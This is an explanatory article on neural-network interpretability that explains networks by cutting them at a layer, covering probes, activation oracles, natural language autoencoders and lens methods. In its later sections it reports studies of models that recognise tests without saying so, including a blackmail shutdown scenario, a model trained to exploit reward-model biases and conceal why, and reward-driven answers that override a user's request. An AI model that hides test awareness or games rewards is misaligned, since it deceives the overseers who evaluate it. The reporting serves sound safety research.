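# Explaining a Neural Network by Cutting It at a Layer: What Separate Accounts of the Two Parts Can Show

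## What it means to cut a network at a layer

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a prediction of the next word. It does this in stages called layers. The first layer computes a list of numbers from the input, the second computes new numbers from that list, and so on until the output. Training sets the constants in this arithmetic, which are called weights. Nobody decides what the numbers in the middle should stand for, and interpretability research exists largely to find out. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace this effort back to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton and others described how a network can spread one concept over many units.

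Since the layers form a chain, an analyst can divide the network between any two consecutive layers and treat it as two parts, the first feeding its output to the second. Much interpretability research does this and then explains only one part, either what the first computes about the input or what the second does with the numbers it receives. Other work explains both parts and joins the accounts. Researchers disagree about how much an account of one part explains and what it takes to join accounts of both.

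Some notation helps. Write F for the whole network and x for its input. The chosen boundary is the cut. All computation from the input up to the cut is the prefix, P, and all computation from the cut to the output is the suffix, S. For a given input the prefix produces a list of numbers z = P(x), the state at the cut, and the suffix turns that state into the output:

F(x) = S(P(x)), or F = S∘P for short.

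The equation holds at every boundary of a plain chain because of how the network computes, so it is not a hypothesis about the network. The choice of boundary still matters for the explanations, because moving the cut moves difficulty from one account to the other. If the cut is at the very beginning, P does nothing and S is the entire network; at the very end, the roles are reversed.

### A network small enough to work by hand

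Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate their method, which derives guarantees from the on/off patterns of neurons, with a network of two inputs and two outputs. Its neurons apply the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones by zero. The first hidden layer computes

a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂).

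The second hidden layer computes

c = ReLU(0.5a − 0.2b) and d = ReLU(−0.5a + 0.1b),

and the two outputs are y₁ = c − d and y₂ = −c + d. These are scores for two classes, and the higher score wins.

For the input (1, −1), the first hidden layer gives a = ReLU(2) = 2 and b = ReLU(0) = 0. The second gives c = ReLU(1) = 1 and d = ReLU(−1) = 0. The outputs are then 1 and −1, so the network predicts class 1.

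We now cut the network after the first hidden layer. The prefix turns (x₁, x₂) into the state z = (a, b), and the suffix is everything after that. Class 1 wins when y₁ > y₂, which amounts to c > d. Neither c nor d can be negative. The number c is positive exactly when 0.5a > 0.2b, or a > 0.4b, and d is positive exactly when 0.1b > 0.5a, or a < 0.2b. Since b is never negative, c and d cannot both be positive. So class 1 wins exactly when a > 0.4b, class 2 wins exactly when a < 0.2b, and when 0.2b ≤ a ≤ 0.4b both scores are zero and the classes tie.

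| Input (x₁, x₂) | State (a, b) | Second layer (c, d) | Output (y₁, y₂) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | class 1 |
| (0, −2) | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | class 1 |
| (11, 9) | (2, 20) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | class 2 |
| (2, 1) | (1, 3) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | tie |
| (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | tie |

The rule a > 0.4b fully describes when the suffix picks class 1, in terms of a and b alone. A rule in terms of the inputs has to include the prefix as well, and it is less neat. If x₁ + x₂ is positive, class 1 wins when 3x₁ > 7x₂; otherwise it wins when x₁ > x₂. Cutting one layer later would make the suffix even simpler, since it would only have to compare c with d. But "class 1 wins when c is larger than d" explains almost nothing, because the prefix would then do nearly all the computation.

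### When the state is complete

The suffix's rule needs both a and b. The inputs (1, −1) and (11, 9) both give a = 2, but the network puts them in different classes because their values of b differ, so an analyst who recorded only a could not determine the class. A cut is complete when every path from input to output crosses it, so that z alone determines the output. In a plain feed-forward network, where each layer takes its input only from the layer before, a cut at any layer boundary is complete if it includes all the numbers there. If x₁ also fed directly into the output, the pair (a, b) would no longer be enough.

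Language models call for more care. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Nearly all current ones are transformers, a design that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe as a set of running vectors, one for each token position. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector already there. This running vector is the residual stream. If h stands for the vectors at all positions as they enter a layer, the layer computes, apart from some rescaling,

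h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

The first step, attention, mixes information across positions. For each position, it computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, then adds in a weighted sum of what those positions hold. The second step, the feed-forward block or MLP, treats each position separately. When researchers say that a layer "reads from" and "writes to" the residual stream, they mean only that it computes something from what the positions hold and adds the result back.

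A complete cut through a standard transformer therefore has to include the residual stream at every token position. Suppose the text is "The capital of Australia is" and the cut is halfway up. The model predicts the next token from the last position, "is", but attention in later layers can still bring in information from the position of "Australia". Two runs with the same vector at "is" and different vectors at "Australia" can end in different predictions. The last position's vector determines the prediction by itself only after the last attention step.

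The output of a single attention or MLP step, at any depth, is not enough for a cut either, because it is one term in a long sum and the other terms reach later layers without passing through that step.

The cut is complete when it includes all positions. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* that every operation in a layer uses only the vectors at all positions and fixed weights, so the vectors at one layer determine those at the next, and so on up to the output. They tested this by giving SmolLM2-135M, a small language model with 30 layers, the question "What is the capital of Australia?" and, separately, "What language is spoken in France?". They then replaced the France question's residual stream with the Australia question's at a single layer and let the remaining layers run. Whichever layer they chose, the output probabilities exactly matched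 those for the Australia question, and the model answered "Canberra". The same match held at all 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B. Given the argument, almost no other result was possible, so the experiment is best seen as a check that the software follows the equations.

The suffix also needs each vector's position in the text. In Gemma 3 4B, most layers restrict attention to a sliding window of recent tokens. When Qasim and colleagues recomputed its attention from the residual stream with a simple procedure that ignored the window, accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test, fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, about the level of guessing.

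### Several tokens, and newer designs

F = S∘P describes one run of the network, which yields one token. To write a sentence, the model runs again with the chosen token added to the end of its input. The suffix's output then feeds into the prefix, so over several tokens the prefix is downstream of the suffix as well as upstream of it. A state at the cut that is complete for the next token is therefore not complete for the whole answer, because the prefix also uses vectors below the cut from earlier positions when it processes each new token. If the model in the swapping experiment had gone on writing after "Canberra", attention in the prefix would have drawn on vectors that still came from the question about France.

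Software for language models also caches some results from earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. These results are the keys and values that attention computes for each position. The key determines how much weight the position receives, and the value is the content it passes on. In a standard transformer, the keys and values at each layer are fixed functions of the residual stream at that layer, so the cache is not a second route around the cut. Qasim and colleagues generated 30 tokens with and without the cache on six models and got identical text each time.

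Some recent models have such routes. In Gemma 4 E2B, a small model from Google, only the first 15 of 35 layers compute their own keys and values. The last 20 reuse those of earlier layers, as the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains. If we cut this network after layer 25, for example, the layers above the cut will use keys and values that never passed through the residual stream at layer 25. A lookup table also gives every layer its own small vector for each token, which depends on the token's identity. Raschka describes this as one extra update at the end of each layer. This route bypasses every cut between layers.

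Another change affects the sum itself. *Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026) replaces the plain sum of all earlier updates with a weighted one, whose weights differ from layer to layer. In Raschka's notation, an ordinary layer receives v₀ + v₁ + v₂ + …, where v₀ is the token's initial vector and the others are the updates so far, while a new layer receives α₀v₀ + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … with its own set of α's. The running total is no longer enough, because the next layer may weight the terms differently. A less resource-intensive version groups the layers into blocks (about eight blocks in the large experiments) and keeps one sum per block. Kimi (2026) built K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on attention residuals. Other networks have several residual streams side by side, and *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) remarks that most interpretability methods assume a single one.

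An analyst can repair all of these cuts by adding whichever numbers are missing from z: the shared keys and values, the per-layer token vectors, the separate updates or block sums, or the other streams. This makes the state larger and less convenient. For Gemma 4 E2B, the repaired state comes close to including the input text itself, so it is unclear how much of a boundary remains.

### What holds without any experiment

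The definitions imply that a complete state determines the output. If P(x) = P(x′), then F(x) = F(x′), even if x and x′ differ. In the toy network, (1, −1) and (0, −2) both lead to the state (2, 0), so every later layer computes the same values for both inputs.

The other is that the prefix can lose information about the input but never add any. The toy network loses a good deal. Every input for which x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ are both zero or less, which is a quarter of the plane, ends up at the single state (0, 0). In the language of information theory, for any property Y that one might want to know, I(Y; z) ≤ I(Y; x): the state tells at most as much about Y as the input did. (The prefix can of course bring in facts stored in its weights. The question about Australia does not contain the word "Canberra", and a state computed from it may well make that word easy to find. But this is knowledge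 from training, applied to the input, and any other copy of the prefix would produce it from the same text.)

In principle, real language models seem to lose almost no information about their input. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in standard text-generating transformers, two different prompts produce different vectors at the last position, with probability one over the random starting weights, and that ordinary training preserves this. The theorem assumes smooth activation functions and a finite set of possible inputs, and the toy network has neither. The team also searched for exceptions by comparing 100,000 prompts pairwise, about five billion pairs, and found none in any model or layer they tested.

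Their algorithm for recovering the prompt uses the states at all positions of one layer. It goes through the text from left to right, tries candidate tokens, runs the prefix with each, and keeps the one whose state matches. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, with GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. The information is therefore in the states, but extracting it required the prefix and a search. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also places the remaining difficulty in computing the answer efficiently. The presence of information about the prompt in z is thus nearly guaranteed and not very informative, but the form of that information can differ from one layer to another.

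The theorem is compatible with the earlier point about single positions. If the last position's vector identifies the whole prompt, then it also logically determines the output. But the suffix does not decode the prompt from that vector. It still uses the vectors at the other positions, so an experimenter can change the output by altering those and leaving the last one alone. Completeness depends on the paths through the network, not on what someone could infer from a vector.

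### Tools that work at a cut

Activations are the numbers a network computes for a particular input, unlike its weights, which are the same for every input. The state z is a collection of activations. It has two entries in the toy network, while the residual stream of a language model has hundreds or thousands for each token in the text. Hardly any of these numbers means something recognisable on its own, so researchers have built tools to read or alter them.

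A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen property from z. It usually computes a weighted sum of z's entries and compares it with a threshold. In the toy network, a probe for "x₁ is larger than x₂" would only have to check whether a is above zero. A probe trained to predict class 1 might learn the suffix's rule, a − 0.4b > 0, even though the suffix only supplies the labels for training.

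A sparse autoencoder doesn't require researchers to choose a property. It learns a large dictionary of directions, usually many more than z has entries, and rewrites each state as a sum of a few of them. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the dictionary is large because networks appear to represent more concepts than they have neurons. They represent these concepts as overlapping directions, so a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. Researchers hope that each dictionary entry will correspond to one concept. They train the autoencoder as a separate model on the states of a finished network, without changing the network.

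Steering means adding a vector to the state and watching the output. Adding (0, 20) to the toy state (2, 0) gives the suffix (2, 20), the state that the input (11, 9) produces, so the output flips to class 2. Adding (−3, 0) instead gives (−1, 0), which no input produces, because a is never negative. In a transformer, one must also choose the token positions at which to add the vector. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) steered OLMo 3 32B, a model with 64 layers, by adding the same vector to the residual stream at each token of one sentence in the prompt, after a chosen layer. Attention in the later layers could then carry the change to the rest of the text.

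Researchers use probes and sparse autoencoders to examine the state the prefix produces, and steering to test what the suffix does with that state. They disagree about which of these amounts to an explanation. Some hold that explaining a network means reading the state, while others prefer to trace the state's effects on the output. Others want both and require the two accounts to involve the same variable, which the prefix computes and the suffix uses. Some reject the layer as a boundary because the mechanisms they care about extend across layers.

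## The view that explaining means reading what the prefix has computed

At a complete cut, the state must contain everything the prefix has computed that will affect the next token. Some researchers therefore treat reading the state as the main task of interpretability. The output shows less of what the model has computed. A language model may infer that its user is a nurse, or that a conversation is a safety test, and produce a reply that mentions neither. If it behaves well because it has recognised a test, testers who look only at its replies will trust it too much. Reading the state could correct their judgement without their needing to know how the prefix reached its conclusion or what dozens of later layers do with it.

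### Probes and sparse autoencoders

The oldest of the reading tools is the linear probe, which Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio proposed in 2016. In its usual form it turns the weighted sum into a probability, p = σ(w·z + b), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With y = 1 for states where the property holds and y = 0 for the rest, training adjusts w and b to minimise the average of

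−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

which is small when p is close to the right label.

Sparse autoencoders, which need no property chosen in advance, came to language models in 2023. In a common version, training minimises

‖z − Df‖² + λ‖f‖₁,

where D is the dictionary of directions and f lists how strongly each one is active. The first term rewards an accurate copy of the state, and the second keeps most entries of f at zero. Neither term rewards directions that a person can understand, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Someone has to name each direction afterwards, usually by looking at the texts on which it is most active, and the name may fit something that merely tends to occur alongside what the direction responds to.

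### Asking a second model about the state

A language model can also do the reading. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer questions about states taken from another copy of the same model. The question comes with placeholder tokens, one for each state. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the state v to the vector h at its placeholder, rescaled to the same length:

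h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

The oracle then answers in words. Its training set had about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about instructions the other model had received, others were yes-or-no questions such as whether a review was positive, and the rest required the oracle to predict the text just before or after the tokens whose states it received.

The hardest tests used twenty versions of Gemma 2 9B, each fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever stating it. Each version processed prompts that did not contain its word. The oracle was trained only on states from the unmodified model, yet it named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. It also guessed often, because it was not trained to express uncertainty.

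Guessing is a serious problem when the reader is itself a language model, because it can answer from its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, examined two earlier readers of this kind. One benchmark asked for facts such as a country's currency. Llama 3.1 8B answered 64% of the questions correctly from the original text without any states, the same score as a trained reader that received the states. The benchmark therefore could not show that the reader had learned anything about the other model. The team next fine-tuned the target model on invented people with invented favourite foods and sports, and both readers scored zero on questions about them. When the team fine-tuned the reader on these people instead of the target, the trained reader still gave the "right" answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending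 on the question, although a faithful reader should have found nothing to report. Some of that may be luck, since each question had at most ten possible answers.

Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of the invented-people test. Their oracles scored about 14% on open models, compared with about 5% for an untrained reader. On Claude Haiku 3.5, the oracles scored 35%. More varied training seems to help the oracles report some of the target's own knowledge, though not reliably.

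### Natural language autoencoders

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, and hardly anyone knows the right answer to "What is this model thinking?". In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that doesn't need them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe a state in English and another to rebuild the state from the description alone. A description counts as good if the rebuilt state is close to the original.

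The first model, the verbalizer, is a full copy of the target. It receives a fixed prompt asking for a description in four or five short snippets, and the state z takes the place of one token's embedding in that prompt. The second, the reconstructor, is a copy of the target that stops at the layer where the state came from, so it starts out as a copy of the prefix. It reads the description, t, and a learned linear map with an offset turns its own final state into an estimate R(t) of the original. The loss is the average squared distance,

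L = E‖z − R(t)‖²,

taken over many states and over the descriptions that the verbalizer samples for them. The team rescales all states to length 1 first, so the descriptions need not convey a state's magnitude. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

1 − L / E‖z − z̄‖²,

where z̄ is the average state. A score of 0 means no improvement on always guessing the average, and 1 means perfect recovery.

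Each training step updates the reconstructor and the verbalizer separately. The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression, with the descriptions fixed, to bring R(t) closer to z. The verbalizer is harder to train because it affects the loss only through the words it samples, so it learns by reinforcement, with −‖z − R(t)‖² as the reward. For the open models, the team samples several descriptions of the same state and compares their rewards. If two descriptions lead to squared errors of 0.2 and 0.4, training makes the first more likely and the second less likely. The reconstructor's weights stay fixed during the verbalizer's update.

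The loss doesn't require readable English, and a verbalizer that starts as a plain copy of the target produces nonsense because it has never received a mid-network state in place of a word. The team therefore begins with a warm start. They cut text snippets off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" at each cut-off. They then train the verbalizer to produce Claude's answer from the state, and the reconstructor to produce the state from Claude's answer. This alone typically explains 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance. Reinforcement learning raises the figure to between 0.6 and 0.8, with a penalty that discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from its initial style. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on sixteen H100 processors.

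### What the descriptions revealed

The team's introductory example is a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Earlier research at Anthropic had found that Claude Haiku 3.5 settles on a rhyme such as "rabbit" before it begins the second line. In Claude Opus 4.6, descriptions of the state at the line break also mentioned a rabbit. To test them, the researchers edited one description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference Δ = R(edited) − R(original), and added it to the model's state at the line break:

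z → z + α‖z‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖.

With a large enough α, "rabbit" disappeared and the line usually ended in "mouse" or "house". The steering worked about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the state with the reconstruction of the edited text did not change Opus 4.6's behaviour, but it worked on Haiku 3.5 at the layer where the earlier research had located the plan.

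Steering with a vector derived from the word "mouse" might make "mouse" more likely whether or not there was a plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt implied that even numbers would earn a reward, the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions. Steering with the difference between the original and edited versions made odd answers much more common, although the edit contained no number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the descriptions capture a belief about the situation. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which the added vector works like an extra line about penalties in the prompt. On that reading, the state affects the choice but need not be a belief. It might instead encode the task instructions or a leaning towards some output. The behaviour also depended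 on small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

The language-switching case provides better evidence because the confirmation came from outside the network. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Descriptions of the states mentioned the eventual language long before the model began writing in it. In one transcript, "Russian" appeared even before the user had mentioned vodka, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the vodka to champagne. The researchers began to suspect faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language, an explanation that questions to an oracle would probably not have led them to. They searched the training data and found such examples.

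The argument that reading helps with safety relies mostly on tests that a model recognises but does not mention. In one of Anthropic's simulations, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but a description of one of its states included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". To measure how common this was, the team described the states at 50 random tokens of each response and flagged the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the method, reports signs of test awareness in 16% of runs of a test for destructive coding, where the model never voiced suspicion. It also reports them on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in less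 than 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

No one can check these figures against what the model really believed, so the team changed conditions that ought to affect such a belief. Steering Opus 4.6 towards representations of being tested raised the measure, and steering it away lowered it. More realistic prompts left the measure equal or lower on all eleven evaluations the team rewrote. Šekrst and Geld accept that some state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but note that a state encoding artificial wording or benchmark formatting would respond in the same way. Their objection is particularly strong for SWE-bench, where some of the flagged descriptions only named the benchmark's format, and recognising a format is very different from suspecting a trap.

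The last test was an audit. Researchers had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of reward models, the models that score answers during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of the biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal the reason. An automated auditor, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting such biases. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with natural language autoencoders and in less than 3% without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. This is a clear improvement, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts, on a model deliberately trained to have a single secret.

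The verbalizer in this audit, however, began as a copy of the deceptive model, so its own weights contained what that model had learned about the Oxford study. It could therefore have mentioned the study even if the state held no trace of it. One result suggests that the state still mattered. Autoencoders trained on a later layer, two-thirds of the way up, mentioned particular biases but not the reward-model idea that unites them. Whether the knowledge came from the weights or the state matters little to an auditor who only wants to know what the model has learned, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to know what was in the state.

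### Invented details and a loss that ignores truth

Many of the statements in these descriptions are false. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, cite Anthropic's finding that for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme are correct, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details. Smaller models do worse. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, had a language model check the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models, which found 76% to 93% of their claims unsupported or contradicted by the source text. One description named Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell where the source sentence gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell.

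Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest working around it by reading for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, which are true more often. They also deleted claims one at a time and found that losing a true claim hurts reconstruction more than losing a false one. In their Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed flat during training, even though this result suggests that training should reduce it. In the open models that Lek and colleagues retrained, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

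The loss explains much of this. Zhang and Turner repeated the warm start on Qwen2.5-7B, except that they asked Claude to write false descriptions related to the text. After reinforcement learning, this autoencoder reconstructed states almost as well as the normal one.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Claims judged plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, normal warm start | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, false warm start | 0.68 | 0.7% |

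The normal version had begun reinforcement learning with 21% plausible claims, so the training made it less truthful. Training does remove text that doesn't help the reconstructor. When the same researchers ended every warm-start description with a call for the destruction of Carthage, the sentence disappeared within 100 steps. But false statements survive when they help the reconstructor find the right region. Claude had usually still quoted the text's final word correctly in the false descriptions, and that may have been enough to recover much of the state.

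In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed one specific claim at a time in descriptions from the released Qwen autoencoder to test whether reconstruction depended on it. Reconstruction depended noticeably on only about 2% of 1,517 claims, which is a lower bound because the test misses many real dependencies. Paraphrasing a description did little harm to reconstruction, but masking its content words ruined it, which suggests that the score depends mostly on the general subject. Fraser-Taliente's team had likewise found that shuffling the snippets, paraphrasing them or translating them into French did little harm, and took this as evidence against a hidden code between the two models. Both readings seem right, since the words can carry their ordinary meaning even if the reconstructor needs only the gist.

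Šekrst and Geld describe the difficulty as a difference between identifying a state and explaining it. Suppose a description reads "words of apology; the model is deciding to soften bad news." The first half may be all that the reconstructor needs. The second half could be wrong and still leave the score unchanged, or even raise it if the wording happens to help the reconstructor. The deletion experiment does not answer this objection because it covered only claims about the input text, not claims about the model's reasoning.

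Lek and colleagues show that the loss can also fail to reward true and useful information. Suppose a state is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, always with length 1. A description that narrows this to "right or left" halves the possibilities, but the average of right and left is zero, so no single guess improves and the expected squared error stays at 2. In general, the best achievable error is 2 − 2‖μ‖, where μ is the average of all states compatible with the description, so information that leaves μ unchanged earns no reward. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the state along with the description and trains it to remove the noise. In the example, the description would then help the reconstructor place a noisy state somewhere between right and up. On Gemma 3 12B, this reduced the share of unsupported claims from 78% to 61%, with about the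 same amount of useful information in the text.

### Present in the state, absent from the description

The descriptions carry information despite their errors. Given the released autoencoders' descriptions without the source text, the judge that found so many false claims in them could still classify the text correctly about 79% to 86% of the time and pick its true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. A fixed verbalizer sees the input only through z, so, like the prefix, it cannot add information about any property Y of the input, and I(Y; t) ≤ I(Y; z). If descriptions reveal Y better than chance over many inputs, the state must contain information about Y. The verbalizer's own knowledge can make a single description misleading, but it cannot create this correlation. The argument fails when Y is a fact about the model that the verbalizer has inherited in its weights,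 as in the audit.

This shows little more than that the information is present. Descriptions of a state seldom address whether the suffix uses it. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected unexpected behaviours from real conversations and measured how changes to the prompt affected them. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function with parameters named max and min in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed them a and b. An AI agent then predicted such effects from the transcript, with or without access to a reading tool. Activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders did not improve its predictions. The tools usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but the natural language autoencoder's text described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of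 the changes that mattered.

A reading also does not show that nothing else is present. Each description covers one token position at one layer, and the reconstruction misses 20% to 40% of the variance. In the blackmail test, Opus 4.6's responses expressed suspicion more often than the autoencoder detected it, partly because 50 random tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long. But the descriptions did not mention the suspicion even at tokens right next to where it was written. An auditor who finds no sign of a hidden motive in such descriptions therefore has only weak evidence that the model lacks one.

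## The view that explaining means tracing what the suffix does with the state

Even an accurate description of a state doesn't establish whether the later layers use what it describes. Some researchers therefore start with the later layers. They care about what a state makes the model do, which an analyst can study without knowing how the state arose.

The case for this view is strong at a complete cut. The prefix's computations can affect the output only by affecting the suffix. Since z seems to retain nearly all of the prompt, the way to identify which of that information matters is by its effect on the output. A researcher can also experiment on the suffix by setting z to any value and running the remaining layers. In the toy network, someone could discover the rule for class 1, a > 0.4b, without learning that a comes from x₁ − x₂.

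The suffix of a large language model has no such short rule. Researchers have instead tried replacing it with a lens, a map from the state directly to words that is simple enough to read.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The final step of a language model is easy to isolate. It rescales the last residual-stream vector at a token position, an operation written "norm" below, and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix U. This matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so it yields one score per token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, described what happens when this step receives a state from the middle of GPT-2: the resulting guesses at the next token often make sense. For the state z at one position, this "logit lens" is

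softmax(U · norm(z)).

The logit lens in effect deletes every layer between the cut and the output. This can work because each layer only adds an update to the running vector, so z already resembles the final vector when the cut is near the end of the network. With an earlier cut, z lacks many of those updates, and different layers may represent the same thing by different directions. Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens gave implausible predictions for the models BLOOM and GPT-Neo. On one passage given to GPT-Neo-2.7B, it showed nothing interpretable before layer 21.

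Their remedy, the tuned lens, corrects the state first:

softmax(U · norm(Az + b)).

Each layer has its own matrix A and offset b. Training adjusts them to make the lens's prediction match the network's final output as closely as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed. On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens did.

An accurate prediction of the output can leave out the steps that lead to it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compared lenses on a question whose answer, "red", depends on first working out "Mars". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way up the network but never ranked "Mars" first. In the earliest layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came entirely from the offset b, which is the same for every input.

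### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee's team at Anthropic proposed a different replacement for the suffix in July 2026. Instead of fitting a map to the model's predictions, they measured how the suffix responds to small changes in the state. Let z_t be the vector at position t at the cut, and r_t′ the final residual-stream vector at position t′. The Jacobian ∂r_t′/∂z_t is a matrix of derivatives, which give the rate at which each number in r_t′ changes as each number in z_t changes. Since attention looks only backwards, z_t can affect only its own position and later ones. The team averaged over all such pairs of positions, and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

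J = E[∂r_t′/∂z_t], with t′ ≥ t.

This yields one matrix per layer. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, then replaces the whole suffix with that matrix and the model's usual final step:

lens(z) = softmax(U · norm(Jz)).

Setting J to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

The averaging is meant to separate a state's general effect on the model's output from its effect in one prompt. Suppose part of a state represents a spider. Strengthening that part slightly will raise the score of "8" if the prompt is a question about how many legs the animal has, and the score of "flies" if the question is about what it eats. These effects are specific to a few prompts, so they shrink in an average over a thousand unrelated texts. But in many contexts the change also makes the word "spider" more likely at some later point, and that effect remains after averaging. The lens's top words are therefore those the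 state would tend to make the model produce across contexts, whether or not the model is about to produce them in the current one.

The toy network shows the arithmetic. Its state is (a, b) and its final vector is (c, d). With the rows of a matrix separated by semicolons, its last step is U = [1, −1; −1, 1]. Because of the ReLU functions, the derivatives depend on the state. At (2, 0) only c responds to small changes, and at (2, 20) only d does:

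Jacobian at (2, 0) = [0.5, −0.2; 0, 0]

Jacobian at (2, 20) = [0, 0; −0.5, 0.1]

Their average is J = [0.25, −0.1; −0.25, 0.05]. Multiplying J by U gives the row (0.5, −0.15) for class 1 and its negative for class 2, so the lens's score for class 1 is 0.5a − 0.15b, which is positive when a > 0.3b. The toy network has no normalisation, so the scores can be compared directly.

| State (a, b) | Network's scores | Logit lens | Jacobian lens |
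|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (1, −1) | (2, −2) | (1, −1) |
| (2, 20) | (−1, 1) | (−18, 18) | (−2, 2) |
| (2, 3) | (0.4, −0.4) | (−1, 1) | (0.55, −0.55) |
| (1, 3) | (0, 0) | (−2, 2) | (0.05, −0.05) |

At (2, 3) the logit lens gives the wrong class because it treats a and b as if they were already c and d. The Jacobian lens gives the right class in every case where the network does not tie. At (1, 3), where the network ties, the Jacobian lens scores class 1 slightly higher because it replaces the band of ties between a = 0.2b and a = 0.4b with a single line at a = 0.3b.

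The position of that line also depends on the prefix, because the J-lens averages over the states the prefix produces. If nine in ten of the averaged states had been class 1 states like (2, 0), the line would have moved to a = 0.38b. So the J-lens's explanation of the suffix is not entirely independent of how states arise. This may matter little in practice, since Gurnee and colleagues tried restricting the texts and token positions in the average and saw no meaningful improvement.

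*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer network. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the logit lens showed "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26, while the J-lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first from layer 22 to 24.

Gurnee and colleagues ran a larger comparison on six sets of prompts. Each prompt required a known intermediate concept that was neither in the prompt nor the next word. The J-lens recovered these concepts more often than the other two lenses on all six sets, although its lead over the logit lens was small on two. Through most of the network, it was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token. The team considers this a strength because the directions that best predicted the output were not the best for exposing the steps before it.

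### The J-space and what it contributes

The team calls each row of the matrix UJ a J-lens vector. Each one is a direction in the residual stream and corresponds to one token. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) describes directions found by other means by listing the tokens whose J-lens vectors match them best. Because there are more tokens than dimensions, a sum of enough J-lens vectors could reproduce any state, so Gurnee and colleagues limit the number. Their J-space contains every point that is a weighted sum of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. The J-space component of a state is the point in J-space nearest to it.

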